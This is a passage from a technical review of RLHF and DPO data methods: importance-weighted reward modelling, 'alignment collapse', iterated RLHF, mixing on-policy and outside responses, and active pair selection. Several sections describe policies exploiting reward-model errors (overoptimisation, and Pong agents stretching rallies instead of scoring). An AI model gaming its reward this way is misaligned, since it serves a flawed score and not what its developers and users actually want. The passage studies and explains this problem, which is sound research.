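| One third each | 43% | 67% |
| River 49.5%, loom 49.5%, thief 1% | 60% | 74% |

With the even mixture, the reward model ranks the river above the loom because the river so often beats the thief. Once the thief becomes rare, the reward model ranks the river and the loom correctly, but its prediction about the thief gets worse. The policy then becomes even less likely to write about thieves, so it produces few comparisons that could reveal the mistake.

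Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses as input and directly predicts which one people prefer. Ideally, it learns the share of people who prefer one response to the other, which doesn't depend on how often the policy writes either response. A developer could then keep adding data to the same preference model instead of relearning the scores each round. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect model, the policy still affects what the model learns. The model also can't learn directly about pairs that never occur.

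### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies similar reasoning to overoptimisation, in which a reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. If the reward model can't represent the evaluator's preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses generally aren't the ones that best fit a later policy's, however much data the developer has.

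Their remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. For a pair $(y,y')$ sampled from the starting policy $\pi_1$, the weight under the current policy $\pi_i$ is

$$w(y,y') = \frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)\,\pi_i(y'\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_1(y'\mid x)}$$

The method requires no new labels, because the developer can compute the weights from the two policies.

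#### What the weights cannot recover

Weighting old data to resemble the current policy's data also reproduces the gaps in the current policy's data. In the earlier example, a policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training, and 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001 afterwards. Among 1,000 pairs from the early policy, about 120 compare A with C. Each gets a weight of 0.016, so together they count for about two comparisons. Pairs of two identical A responses each get a weight of 2.7, although they carry no information.

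Importance weighting is therefore suited to correcting scores for responses the policy now writes. If the reward model underrates C, weighting makes that error harder to correct because it discounts the labels that could have corrected it.

The method also works poorly for responses that the starting policy rarely produced. In theory, it only requires the starting policy to give some probability to every response the current policy can produce, and language models meet this condition. But a response can't be reweighted if the dataset has no comparison involving it. If the dataset has only one, that comparison may get a very large weight, and a single unusual label could then distort the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

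#### How much the weighting helped

Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights in a small two-dimensional task. Their reward model had just four hidden units, so it could be accurate only in a limited region. Ordinary training stagnated, but retraining the reward model with the weights moved that region along with the policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

The language model experiments used importance weights raised to the power of 0.001 to reduce their variance. This step alone turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The weights were therefore nearly equal, so it's hard to attribute the gains to importance weighting.

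The method also replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy at each stage. The next table separates the effects for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. It gives the share of summaries that a simulated evaluator preferred to the reference summaries, based on one training run per method. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

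| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new reference policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference policy alone produced about two thirds of the total gain. That change also removes the fixed lower limit on each response's probability, so it may improve quality while making underrated responses even rarer.

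### How a policy influences its own reward model

Gauthier and colleagues study what happens when the developer retrains the reward model on the policy's latest responses. An ordinary policy update treats the reward model as fixed. But a change in the policy also changes the reward model's next training set, which changes the scores the policy later receives.

Let ω be the policy's parameters and θ the reward model's. Let $\theta^*(\omega)$ be the parameters that the reward model reaches after training on that policy's responses. If $J(\omega,\theta)$ is the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, the full gradient has two terms:

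$$\frac{dJ}{d\omega} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \omega}}_{\text{standard gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \omega}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The standard gradient shows how to change the policy to raise its score under the current reward model. The steering term accounts for how a policy change affects future scores by changing the data used to retrain the reward model. Ordinary RLHF omits this term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the omission can cause "alignment collapse", a feedback loop in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and retraining fails to stop it.

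The reward model's score for a response is the sum of the response's true value and an error. The policy is trained only on that sum, so it moves towards responses with large positive errors. Evaluators then reject some of those responses, and retraining the reward model may lower their scores. By that time, the policy may have moved to other responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. The developer corrects one error after another without getting a reward model that is accurate on whatever responses the policy moves to.

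#### A case in which retraining never changes direction

An idealised example from Gauthier and colleagues shows how an error can persist despite unlimited, perfectly accurate feedback. The policy outputs a list of numbers $y$, and the reward model scores it as $w\cdot y$, where $w$ is a list of weights. The policy's objective subtracts a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ from this score, which stands in for the KL penalty. The best output is then $y=w/\beta$, which points in the same direction as $w$.

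The developer next compares the predicted score with the true value $U(y)$ and updates the weights by gradient descent. Leaving out a small decay term, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\big(U(y)-w\cdot y\big)\,y = \Big(1+\frac{\eta}{\beta}\big(U(y)-w\cdot y\big)\Big)\,w$$

where η is the step size. The new weights are a multiple of the old ones. Feedback can make them longer or shorter, but never changes their direction. If the initial direction is wrong, the policy never tries another one and the evaluator never gets to judge one. Under the conditions of the proof, the output also settles beyond the best point along the line it's confined to.

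This is an extreme case of the information bound, because the policy has no randomness and its outputs never vary in any other direction.

#### Restoring the missing term

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an approximation of the steering term to the policy's objective. For a response with true value $U(y)$, the simplified correction is proportional to

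$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta r(y)\big\|^2$$

The correction lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. It is larger when training on the response would change the response's score more. It can therefore help an underrated response recover, provided the policy still generates that response.

The true value is usually unknown, so a second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the last change to the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the method treats the response as probably still overrated.

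The full steering term could do harm because it favours any response that will raise the policy's future scores when the developer retrains on it, which could include responses that make the reward model too generous. The simplified correction limits this by including only how training on a response changes that response's own score. So the gradient formula doesn't prove that a foresighted policy will serve the evaluator better, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

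#### Results in toy settings

In one simulation, the policy outputs 50 numbers, of which only the first three affect the true value. The true value peaks at a particular point, but the reward model is linear, so it can't represent a peak. Ordinary training put more and more weight on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and the true value fell. With FPO, the policy came close to the best output.

The next simulation ran for 4,000 rounds and used a small neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model. The network trained on the latest 50 outputs, five of which were new each round. The ordinary policy approached the best output and then drifted away, while the FPO policy reached it. However, FPO's correction used the true value of each output, which a developer wouldn't know.

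Simpler changes also worked. When Gauthier and colleagues enlarged the network's layers to 256 units, ordinary training largely avoided collapse. Retaining all past data with the original network also brought the policy close to the optimum, but increasing the store from one output to 500 didn't reliably help. In this setting, collapse depended heavily on the reward model being too small or training on too little of its past data.

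#### Results with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the policy generated eight short candidates, the method picked one, and the policy trained to imitate it. The reward model learned from a comparison between that candidate and a response from a frozen copy of the original Llama model. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

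| Comparison | First method wins | Second method wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with true preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The version with true preferences had a clear advantage, but it also had more information. It used the simulated evaluator's preferences about all eight candidates to pick one, whereas ordinary training used only the reward model's scores. Lookahead FPO is the fairer comparison, and its lead was small. If the methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would have a 2.9% chance of occurring, according to a one-sided test. That figure doesn't account for variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

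The simulated evaluator gave higher values to text that the original Llama model assigned high probability, so it didn't directly measure truth or helpfulness. The experiment compares the trained models only with one another, not with the model they started from. The results suggest that the correction can help, but they don't establish that ordinary training caused collapse in a language model.

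### Evidence that repeated rounds reduce overoptimisation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated evaluator. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The learned reward models had only 70 or 160 million parameters, so they had to approximate a more complex evaluator.

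The gap between the scores from the learned reward model and those from the simulated evaluator narrowed with each round. In the first round, the evaluator's average score turned negative once the policy reached a KL divergence of roughly 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the evaluator's average score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

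Wolf and colleagues also looked at the full distributions of scores from the learned reward model and the evaluator, which showed part of the problem that average scores missed. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, and they diverged fastest in the first round. New comparisons widened the range where the reward model was reliable, but further training could still take the policy outside it.

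#### Pooling data

Wolf and colleagues tried several ways of using data from earlier rounds. Pooling all comparisons worked best, most clearly at moderate divergences from the starting policy. Training on a sample of constant size drawn from all the batches was only slightly better than training on the latest batch alone.

This suggests that pooling helped mainly because it provided more comparisons. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as a single batch, while the mixed sample had the same variety of sources without the extra data. The experiment didn't measure rare responses separately, so old comparisons may still matter for them.

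Combining reward models was a weaker substitute for pooling. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using only the latest model. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round.

#### Restarting the policy

The starting policy also mattered. Restarting each round from the original SFT model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average evaluator score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which they attribute partly to falling entropy.

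Starting from a blend of the old and new policies' parameters led to steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but it couldn't fix training runs that had already overoptimised badly.

A restart restores abandoned responses to their original probability, so a policy can return to them if the new reward model scores them higher. It doesn't by itself provide new labels for those responses. In this study, the comparisons for each round came from the policy trained in the previous round, before the restart.

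### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differed in several ways that affect how easily a reward model can recover. The table's column for Wolf and colleagues describes their most successful version.

| Feature | Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4,000 | 500 | 4 |
| New judgments per round | 5 | 1 | 1,000 |
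| Data for retraining | Latest 50 outputs | Latest comparisons | All comparisons so far |
| Reward model | Two layers of 32 units | Only the final layer of a language model learns | Small language model, retrained from the same starting point |
| Policy at the start of a round | Latest policy | Latest policy | Original SFT model |

Additional tests by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that data retention and the size of the reward model are likely reasons their results differed from those of Wolf and colleagues. When they kept all past data or used a larger network, their simulation behaved much more like Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when they continued from the latest policy and trained the reward model on a dataset of constant size, which is closer to the conditions under which Gauthier and colleagues saw collapse.

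The number of rounds and the number of judgments collected in each could also matter. Four rounds may be too few for a slow drift to appear, while an error in the reward model is unlikely to be corrected before the policy changes again if the loop collects only one to five judgments at a time. No experiment has varied all these features together, so their relative importance is uncertain. The evidence supports the claim that iterated RLHF can collapse if the reward model is too limited or forgets too much, but not that it generally collapses. Pooling data and restarting the policy make collapse less likely.

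These safeguards mostly address overrated responses. Wolf and colleagues measured overoptimisation on the policy's own outputs, so a good response the policy never wrote wouldn't have widened the gap between the two scores. The flattening after three rounds could mean that few errors remained, or that the policy had stopped finding better responses.

A developer can diagnose a known error by training a larger reward model on the same pooled comparisons. If the error disappears, the original reward model was probably too small to fit the evidence. If it remains, the comparisons may not contain the evidence. A fixed set of outside responses can reveal errors on responses the policy no longer writes, but correcting them requires training comparisons that include such responses.

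## Mixing in responses from other models and earlier versions

A developer can get the missing responses from an earlier version of the policy, from another model or from people. These outside responses widen the range of text that evaluators judge, but some labels then go to text the policy would never write. Experiments have given mixed results on whether the wider range is worth those labels. The outcome seems to depend largely on the task, on how good the policy already is, and on whether each comparison pairs an outside response with one of the policy's own.

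### What an outside response adds and costs

For an on-policy pair, the ceiling on information is half the covariance of the features across the policy's responses. If one response comes from the policy π and the other comes independently from an outside source μ, the ceiling becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\mathcal{I}(y,y')\big] \;\preceq\; \tfrac14\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(\phi)+\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu}(\phi)+(m_\pi-m_\mu)(m_\pi-m_\mu)^{\top}\Big]$$

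where $m_\pi$ and $m_\mu$ are the average features of each source's responses. A policy that always writes the same response has zero covariance, but the other two terms can still be positive.

In the earlier example, training reduced response C from 10% of the policy's output to 0.1%. Suppose the developer still has the early version of the policy and uses it as the outside source.

| Source of the two responses | Pairs that compare C with another response | Pairs needed for 100 such comparisons |
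|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 0.2% | 50,000 |
| One from each version | 10% | 1,000 |
| Both from the early version | 18% | 560 |

Mixing in responses from earlier versions of the policy can only reintroduce kinds of responses that the policy used to produce. This limit applied to Anthropic's snapshots and Meta's reuse of old samples. Another model may produce kinds of responses that no version of the policy ever did.

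The third term in the formula can be large without being useful. Suppose the outside model begins every answer with a long introduction and the policy never does. The labels then mostly measure whether evaluators like long introductions, and a thousand such pairs may provide little information about looms. Comparisons also provide little information when the outside response is much worse than the policy's.

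Outside responses affect a DPO policy directly, because DPO trains only on the responses in its comparisons. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, point out that the DPO loss has no explicit signal to promote a good response that is missing from the data. The probability of such a response may still rise or fall as a side effect of training on similar responses. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference training as reshaping what a model already produces more than broadening it.

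### Pairing within a source or across sources

The pairs in a mixed dataset can each come from a single source, or each can compare a policy response with one from another source.

If both responses in each pair come from the same source, and the policy and the outside source never write the same response, adding five points to the reward model's score for every outside response would change none of its predicted choices. The comparisons alone can't determine whether the outside responses are better than the policy's, so the reward model has to infer this from features that vary within both sources. Pairs with one response from each source measure the difference directly.

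Those pairs carry a different risk, which is that the source may give away the label. If the outside response always wins, a reward model can predict every label by recognising the outside model's style. Pan and colleagues derived a formula that shows what happens in DPO. If the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

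$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If all chosen responses come from an outside model and all rejected ones come from the reference policy, then at β = 1 the trained policy exactly copies the outside model. At β = 0.1 it overshoots. If the outside model writes a response twice as often as the reference policy does, training multiplies that response's probability by 1,024 before rescaling. The policy therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the outside model, whether or not evaluators care about it.

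#### An experiment with pairs across sources

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of pairing responses. For each prompt, they collected four responses from the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and four from a pool of other open models. A larger language model scored each response from 0 to 9. They then trained with DPO on four pairs per prompt.

The best method paired one on-policy response with each of the four outside ones. Averaged over six benchmarks, it scored 2.56 points higher than using only on-policy pairs and 1.38 points higher than using only outside pairs. All methods had the same distribution of score gaps, so larger gaps can't explain the advantage. Adding mixing to a recipe that already selected pairs with suitable gaps and high scores produced a smaller gain, raising the average from 43.96 to 44.61.

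He and colleagues then kept half the responses in the pairs on-policy and half from outside, but chose the winner of each pair by its source. The table gives the average over three benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.87 |
| Either source can win | 29.39 |
| Policy's response always wins | 23.37 |
| Outside response always wins | 15.88 |

When the outside response was always preferred, training left the model slightly worse than it started. He et al. suspect that the model learned to tell the sources apart instead of what makes a response good, and that DPO suppressed the model's own way of writing. Larger score gaps may also have contributed, because these two datasets paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. In a separate test, training on pairs with gaps of four or more points gave results 5.42 points worse than training on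 pairs with gaps of two or three.

Using a predictable source of responses isn't always harmful. Temporal Self-Rewarding took many of its rejected responses from the initial model and still improved on ordinary self-rewarding. An earlier version of the same model may differ less in style from the current one, which would make style a less useful shortcut for telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

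### The 2024 debate about on-policy data

In 2024, researchers mostly asked whether on-policy data was better than off-policy data, and less often how to combine the two. One of the most careful comparisons, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), used four public datasets, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the simulated evaluator.

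Both methods began with the same labelled comparisons. The offline method trained the policy on them directly. The online method first fitted a smaller preference model to them, then used it to judge fresh responses from the policy throughout training. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent, and their best results were also better.

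Tang and colleagues tested whether wider coverage could explain the advantage of online training. They saved all the comparisons from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy had the same responses to learn from as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, which came from Chatbot Arena, it nearly matched the online policy. Shuffling the comparisons only slightly did no harm. A comparison seems most useful for training while the policy is still likely to generate similar responses.

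Using responses from a strong policy wasn't enough either. When Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, the resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model.

Tajwar and colleagues also favoured on-policy sampling that year, while Ivison and colleagues found only small gains from it. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, say such results are hard to reconcile because some studies changed the training algorithm along with the data, and because Tajwar and colleagues worked in a controlled setting that differs from ordinary preference training. *3D-Properties* (2024) reported that DPO training on maths problems worked best and was most stable when both responses in each pair came from the policy.

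More recent evidence also shows that outside data can be a poor replacement for on-policy data. *CroCo* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on pairs written by another model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, while EuroLLM's own pairs gave better results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to who wrote the responses, not their quality. The experiment didn't test pairs from a more varied pool of outside models, or a mix of outside and on-policy responses.

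#### How much comes from the preference model

The online method in Tang and colleagues' experiment took its labels from a preference model fitted once to the original comparisons, so it never collected new judgments from the simulated evaluator. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, note that more sampling can't then add information about the evaluator. They ask why iterative DPO, which uses such a model to label fresh responses each round, still beats offline DPO.

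Their answer is that the separate preference model accounts for part of the gap. It judged new responses more accurately than the offline policy's own implicit scores did, although both had trained on the same comparisons. Their method, preference distillation, passes this advantage on to the policy without generating any new responses:

1. Fit a separate preference model to the original comparisons.
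2. Use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that each chosen response would win.
3. Train the policy on the same pairs with DPO, but replace the target of 1 for the chosen response with $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$.

With α at 0.5, a pair that the preference model scores 60–40 gets a target of 0.8. The policy then learns less from a label that could easily have been reversed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a simulated evaluator. The average win rate was 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for distillation and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO. Distillation took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but distillation closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Training on the policy's own responses may account for the other half.

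With 45% of the labels flipped at random, the win rate of iterative DPO fell with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, while offline DPO reached 37.6% and distillation 39.9%. Repeated rounds made the policy worse when the preference model labelling its outputs was not corrected.

A developer can't infer from a rising win rate that on-policy rounds are revealing more about the evaluator, because the policy may only be getting better at using what the preference model already learned. Distillation also extracts more from the existing comparisons without adding evidence about responses they don't include.

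### Which tasks benefit from outside responses

Li and Khashabi kept the algorithm fixed and changed the source of the data. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from many models. The off-policy pairs came from that dataset, and the on-policy pairs came from the model they were about to train. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets of pairs.

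For Llama 3.1 8B, the better source depended on the task. The table shows the on-policy version's lead over the off-policy version in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Type of prompt | Lead of on-policy data (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maths | +5.72 |
| Coding | +7.02 |
| Creative writing | −2.85 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 |

This fits the idea that outside responses help most when many different answers could be good. A maths problem usually has one correct answer, so the model mainly needs to learn which of its own attempts fail. A request for a poem has many good answers that one model may never write. The evidence for the last two rows is weak because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a three-point difference on one type of prompt could be chance.

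The results for a mixture are stronger. Li and Khashabi trained on the same number of pairs in every run, and for the mixture they drew from the two sources with equal probability. The table shows win rates over all AlpacaEval prompts.

| Training data | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.52% | 24.36% |
| Off-policy | 14.23% | 27.87% |
| On-policy | 15.17% | 27.28% |
| Equal mixture | 20.64% | 29.41% |

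The mixture also performed best with a second dataset, HelpSteer2, where Tülu 3 scored 21.11% with the mixture and 15.26% with on-policy data. It had the highest average on eight other benchmarks too. The formula for the mixture combines two datasets of pairs, which suggests that each pair came from a single source. If so, mixing helped even without direct comparisons between the policy's responses and outside ones.

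#### Variety or quality

Li and Khashabi also tried to get more variety from the Llama model itself. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered its win rate after training from 26.9% to 26.2%. Prompting it for responses unlike its previous ones lowered the win rate to 21.4%. They inspected the responses and found them varied but often poor.

The mixture's responses had a much higher average reward than any of these, −3.39 compared with −9.44 at a temperature of 1, so its advantage may come partly from better responses and not only from more varied ones. Another of their tests supports this explanation. They trained on subsets of the outside pairs chosen by four different criteria, and the pairs with the highest total reward usually gave the best results. Pairs whose two responses differed most did less well. Keeping only the best 40% of the outside pairs also improved the mixture.

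This matches Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most in DPO, while the quality of the rejected ones makes little difference. Neither result measures how much the comparisons reveal about the evaluator. A pair of good but similar responses can train a policy well even if comparing them provides no information about looms.

### When outside responses help most

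Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* that the better source of data can change during training. They gave each model two rounds of DPO and tried every order of on-policy data and outside data from UltraFeedback. They sampled new responses from the current model before each on-policy round. PairRM, a small preference model, supplied all the labels.

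The table shows how much each kind of data improved the AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the policy's responses beat outside ones before the round began.

| Model and previous training | Gain from outside data | Gain from on-policy data | Policy's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, none | 12.65 | 5.58 | 40% |
| Zephyr, one outside round | 3.00 | 12.51 | 66% |
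| Zephyr, one on-policy round | 8.52 | 5.46 | 58% |
| Llama 3, none | 3.14 | 9.45 | 62% |
| Llama 3, one outside round | 0.10 | 12.84 | 66% |
| Llama 3, one on-policy round | 2.32 | 10.48 | 69% |

Zephyr, which had been through SFT but no preference training, reached a win rate of 33.3% after training on outside data followed by on-policy data, compared with 19.2% after two on-policy rounds. Llama 3, which had already been through RLHF, did better with on-policy data every time. For Phi-2, a weaker 2.7-billion-parameter model, the first on-policy round lowered the score by 1.6 points, while outside data raised it slightly.

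#### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model seldom writes good responses, so it learns little from its own samples and benefits most from varied outside data. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already write good responses and learns more from comparing high-quality ones.

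Zephyr was trained on response pairs written by Llama 3 to separate the effect of variety from that of authorship. These pairs were less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs and of higher quality. In the first round, they added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses. After a first round on data from outside Zephyr, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from a second round of UltraFeedback data.

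This supports the account, but Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points at that later stage, so it still seems to matter which model wrote the responses. Sun and colleagues also measured variety as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, calculated under the model they were training. That difference can be large even when both responses express the same idea.

#### The boundary test

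Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing the next round's data. For each prompt, the developer takes two responses from the policy and two from the outside dataset, and the preference model compares each policy response with each outside response. If the outside responses win more often, the developer should train on outside data; otherwise, on-policy data should work better. They used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

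With DPO, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases across five models, although in several cases the two sources differed by less than a point. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the policy's responses won 58% of comparisons but outside data still helped more. With GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length, the policy's responses won only 46% of the time, so the test's result can depend on the judge.

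The test measures quality but not variety, which is a serious weakness if the policy has narrowed. Suppose a policy always compares time to a river and writes so well that it beats 70% of outside responses. By this test, the developer should use on-policy data, even though the resulting pairs would be nearly identical. The 30% that beat the policy might include most of the responses that compare time to a loom. A developer should therefore check which kinds of outside response beat the policy, as well as how many.

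### Why sampling once is a weak test of narrowing

Li and Khashabi, like He and colleagues, sampled their on-policy responses once, from the starting model, before DPO began, so by the end of training the "on-policy" half of the data came from an earlier version of the model. These experiments compare a single model's responses with those of a varied pool. They don't show what outside responses contribute after the policy's outputs have narrowed for ten rounds. Sun and colleagues resampled, but for only two rounds.

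Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* how much the timing of sampling can matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO, labeled the responses with a fixed reward model, and varied how often they replaced the model that wrote them with the latest version.

| When the model that writes the responses is replaced | AlpacaEval win rate |
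|---|---|
| Never | 53.2% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| Every update | 83.1% |

A one-off sample is a poor substitute for continued on-policy training, so mixtures might have a smaller advantage over fresh on-policy data than over the stale data in these studies. But a policy in its tenth round probably produces less varied responses than the starting model, so outside responses would add more information. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

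Responses from a slightly earlier version of the policy worked almost as well as responses from the current one. In maths, replacing the model that generates the responses every 100 updates worked about as well as replacing it at every step. Using recent versions therefore does little harm to training quality, but it probably adds little variety. To recover responses that the policy no longer produces, a developer needs an older version that still produced them.

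### Choosing and revising the ratio

An equal mixture of on-policy and outside pairs is a reasonable starting point. Li and Khashabi tried several ratios, and an equal mixture gave the best AlpacaEval results with both of their models. But those results come from one stage of training with one dataset, and a weak model may need more outside data at first. The best ratio can also differ by task, with more on-policy pairs for maths and code and more outside pairs for open-ended writing.

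How much a developer learns about the evaluator depends more on the number of outside responses than on their share of the data. Suppose looms appear in 20% of outside responses and almost never in the policy's. If each pair contains one response from each source, the developer needs about 500 pairs to get 100 comparisons that involve a loom, which is enough to detect an error of about half a point in the evaluator's score for looms. Those 500 pairs are half of a round of 1,000 but only 5% of a round of 10,000. If looms appeared in only 5% of outside responses, the developer would need 2,000 pairs.

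After each round, the developer can group the outside responses by kind and compare the evaluators' choices with the reward model's predictions. Suppose the reward model predicted that looms would win 20% of 100 comparisons and they won 40%. The difference is about four standard errors, so the reward model underrates looms and more of these comparisons would be useful. If looms won about 20%, the developer can use most of those labels elsewhere. A few of these comparisons should continue, because the policy's own responses will change and the old result may not hold against the new ones.

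The share of distinct on-policy pairs is a useful second signal. If it falls while some kinds of outside responses still beat the policy's, the developer should add more of those kinds. If the policy's pairs remain varied and outside responses lose as predicted, the developer can reduce the share of outside responses.

A developer with a separate reward model can also train it on a wide mixture that includes old comparisons, while training the policy on its own fresh responses. This avoids pushing the policy to imitate another model's style. DPO uses the same pairs to learn preferences and to train the policy, so the developer must ensure that responses from each source are sometimes preferred.

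These rules follow from the information calculations and short experiments. None of the mixing studies here revised a ratio over many rounds, and Sun and colleagues leave gradual, adaptive mixing to future research. A developer could test it by running a fixed ratio and a revised one side by side with equal labelling budgets, then comparing the reward models' accuracy on a fixed set of outside responses as well as the policies' win rates.

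## Choosing which pairs to have labelled

A language model can write far more responses than people can judge, so a developer can sample many responses to a prompt and ask evaluators to compare only the pair whose label should teach the reward model most. Most of these "active learning" methods select pairs that plausible reward models rank differently, because the label will then be evidence against some of those models. In one large simulation, a system that selected pairs this way matched ordinary training with less than a tenth of the labels. In other experiments, active learning did no better than choosing pairs at random.

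### First use with deep networks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. To choose which pairs of clips people would compare next, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

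In tests with simulated labels, this selection had mixed results and did worse than random choice on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their variance measure a crude approximation and suggested that a better rule would estimate the value of each answer. *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from selection in a similar comparison on simulated control tasks, also with a pool ten times the required size.

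The timing of the labelling had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, because the agent's behaviour changed as it trained. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

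### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested pair selection on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension, with one comparison per prompt. Their simulated evaluator was a reward model built from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

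#### How the method picks a pair

For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the evaluator's choice for every pair, and the method requests a label for the pair with the largest variance:

$$(y_*,y'_*)=\arg\max_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y)-r_z(x,y')\big)\big]$$

Here $z$ indexes the networks and $r_z$ is network $z$'s score. The variance is zero if every network predicts 50%, and 0.16 if half predict 90% and half predict 10%. It is an easily computed substitute for the mutual information between the label and the reward model's weights.

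The networks all take as input the same features, which the main reward model computes just before its final layers, so together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each network adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a second network trained on the labels. Training can cancel out the random differences where there are plenty of labels, so the networks' outputs should differ mostly where labels are scarce.

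#### The four algorithms

Asghari and colleagues compared this method, which they call information-directed exploration, with three others.

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent for labelling | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Initial model | Two random samples | After all labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random samples | At each replacement, by retraining from the initial model |
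| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two chosen at random from 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The pair with the largest variance among 16 | After every 64 labels |

To test a policy, Asghari and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which produces the same response to a prompt every time. To collect labels, they sampled each token from the five most likely, which made the responses varied enough for a comparison to be informative.

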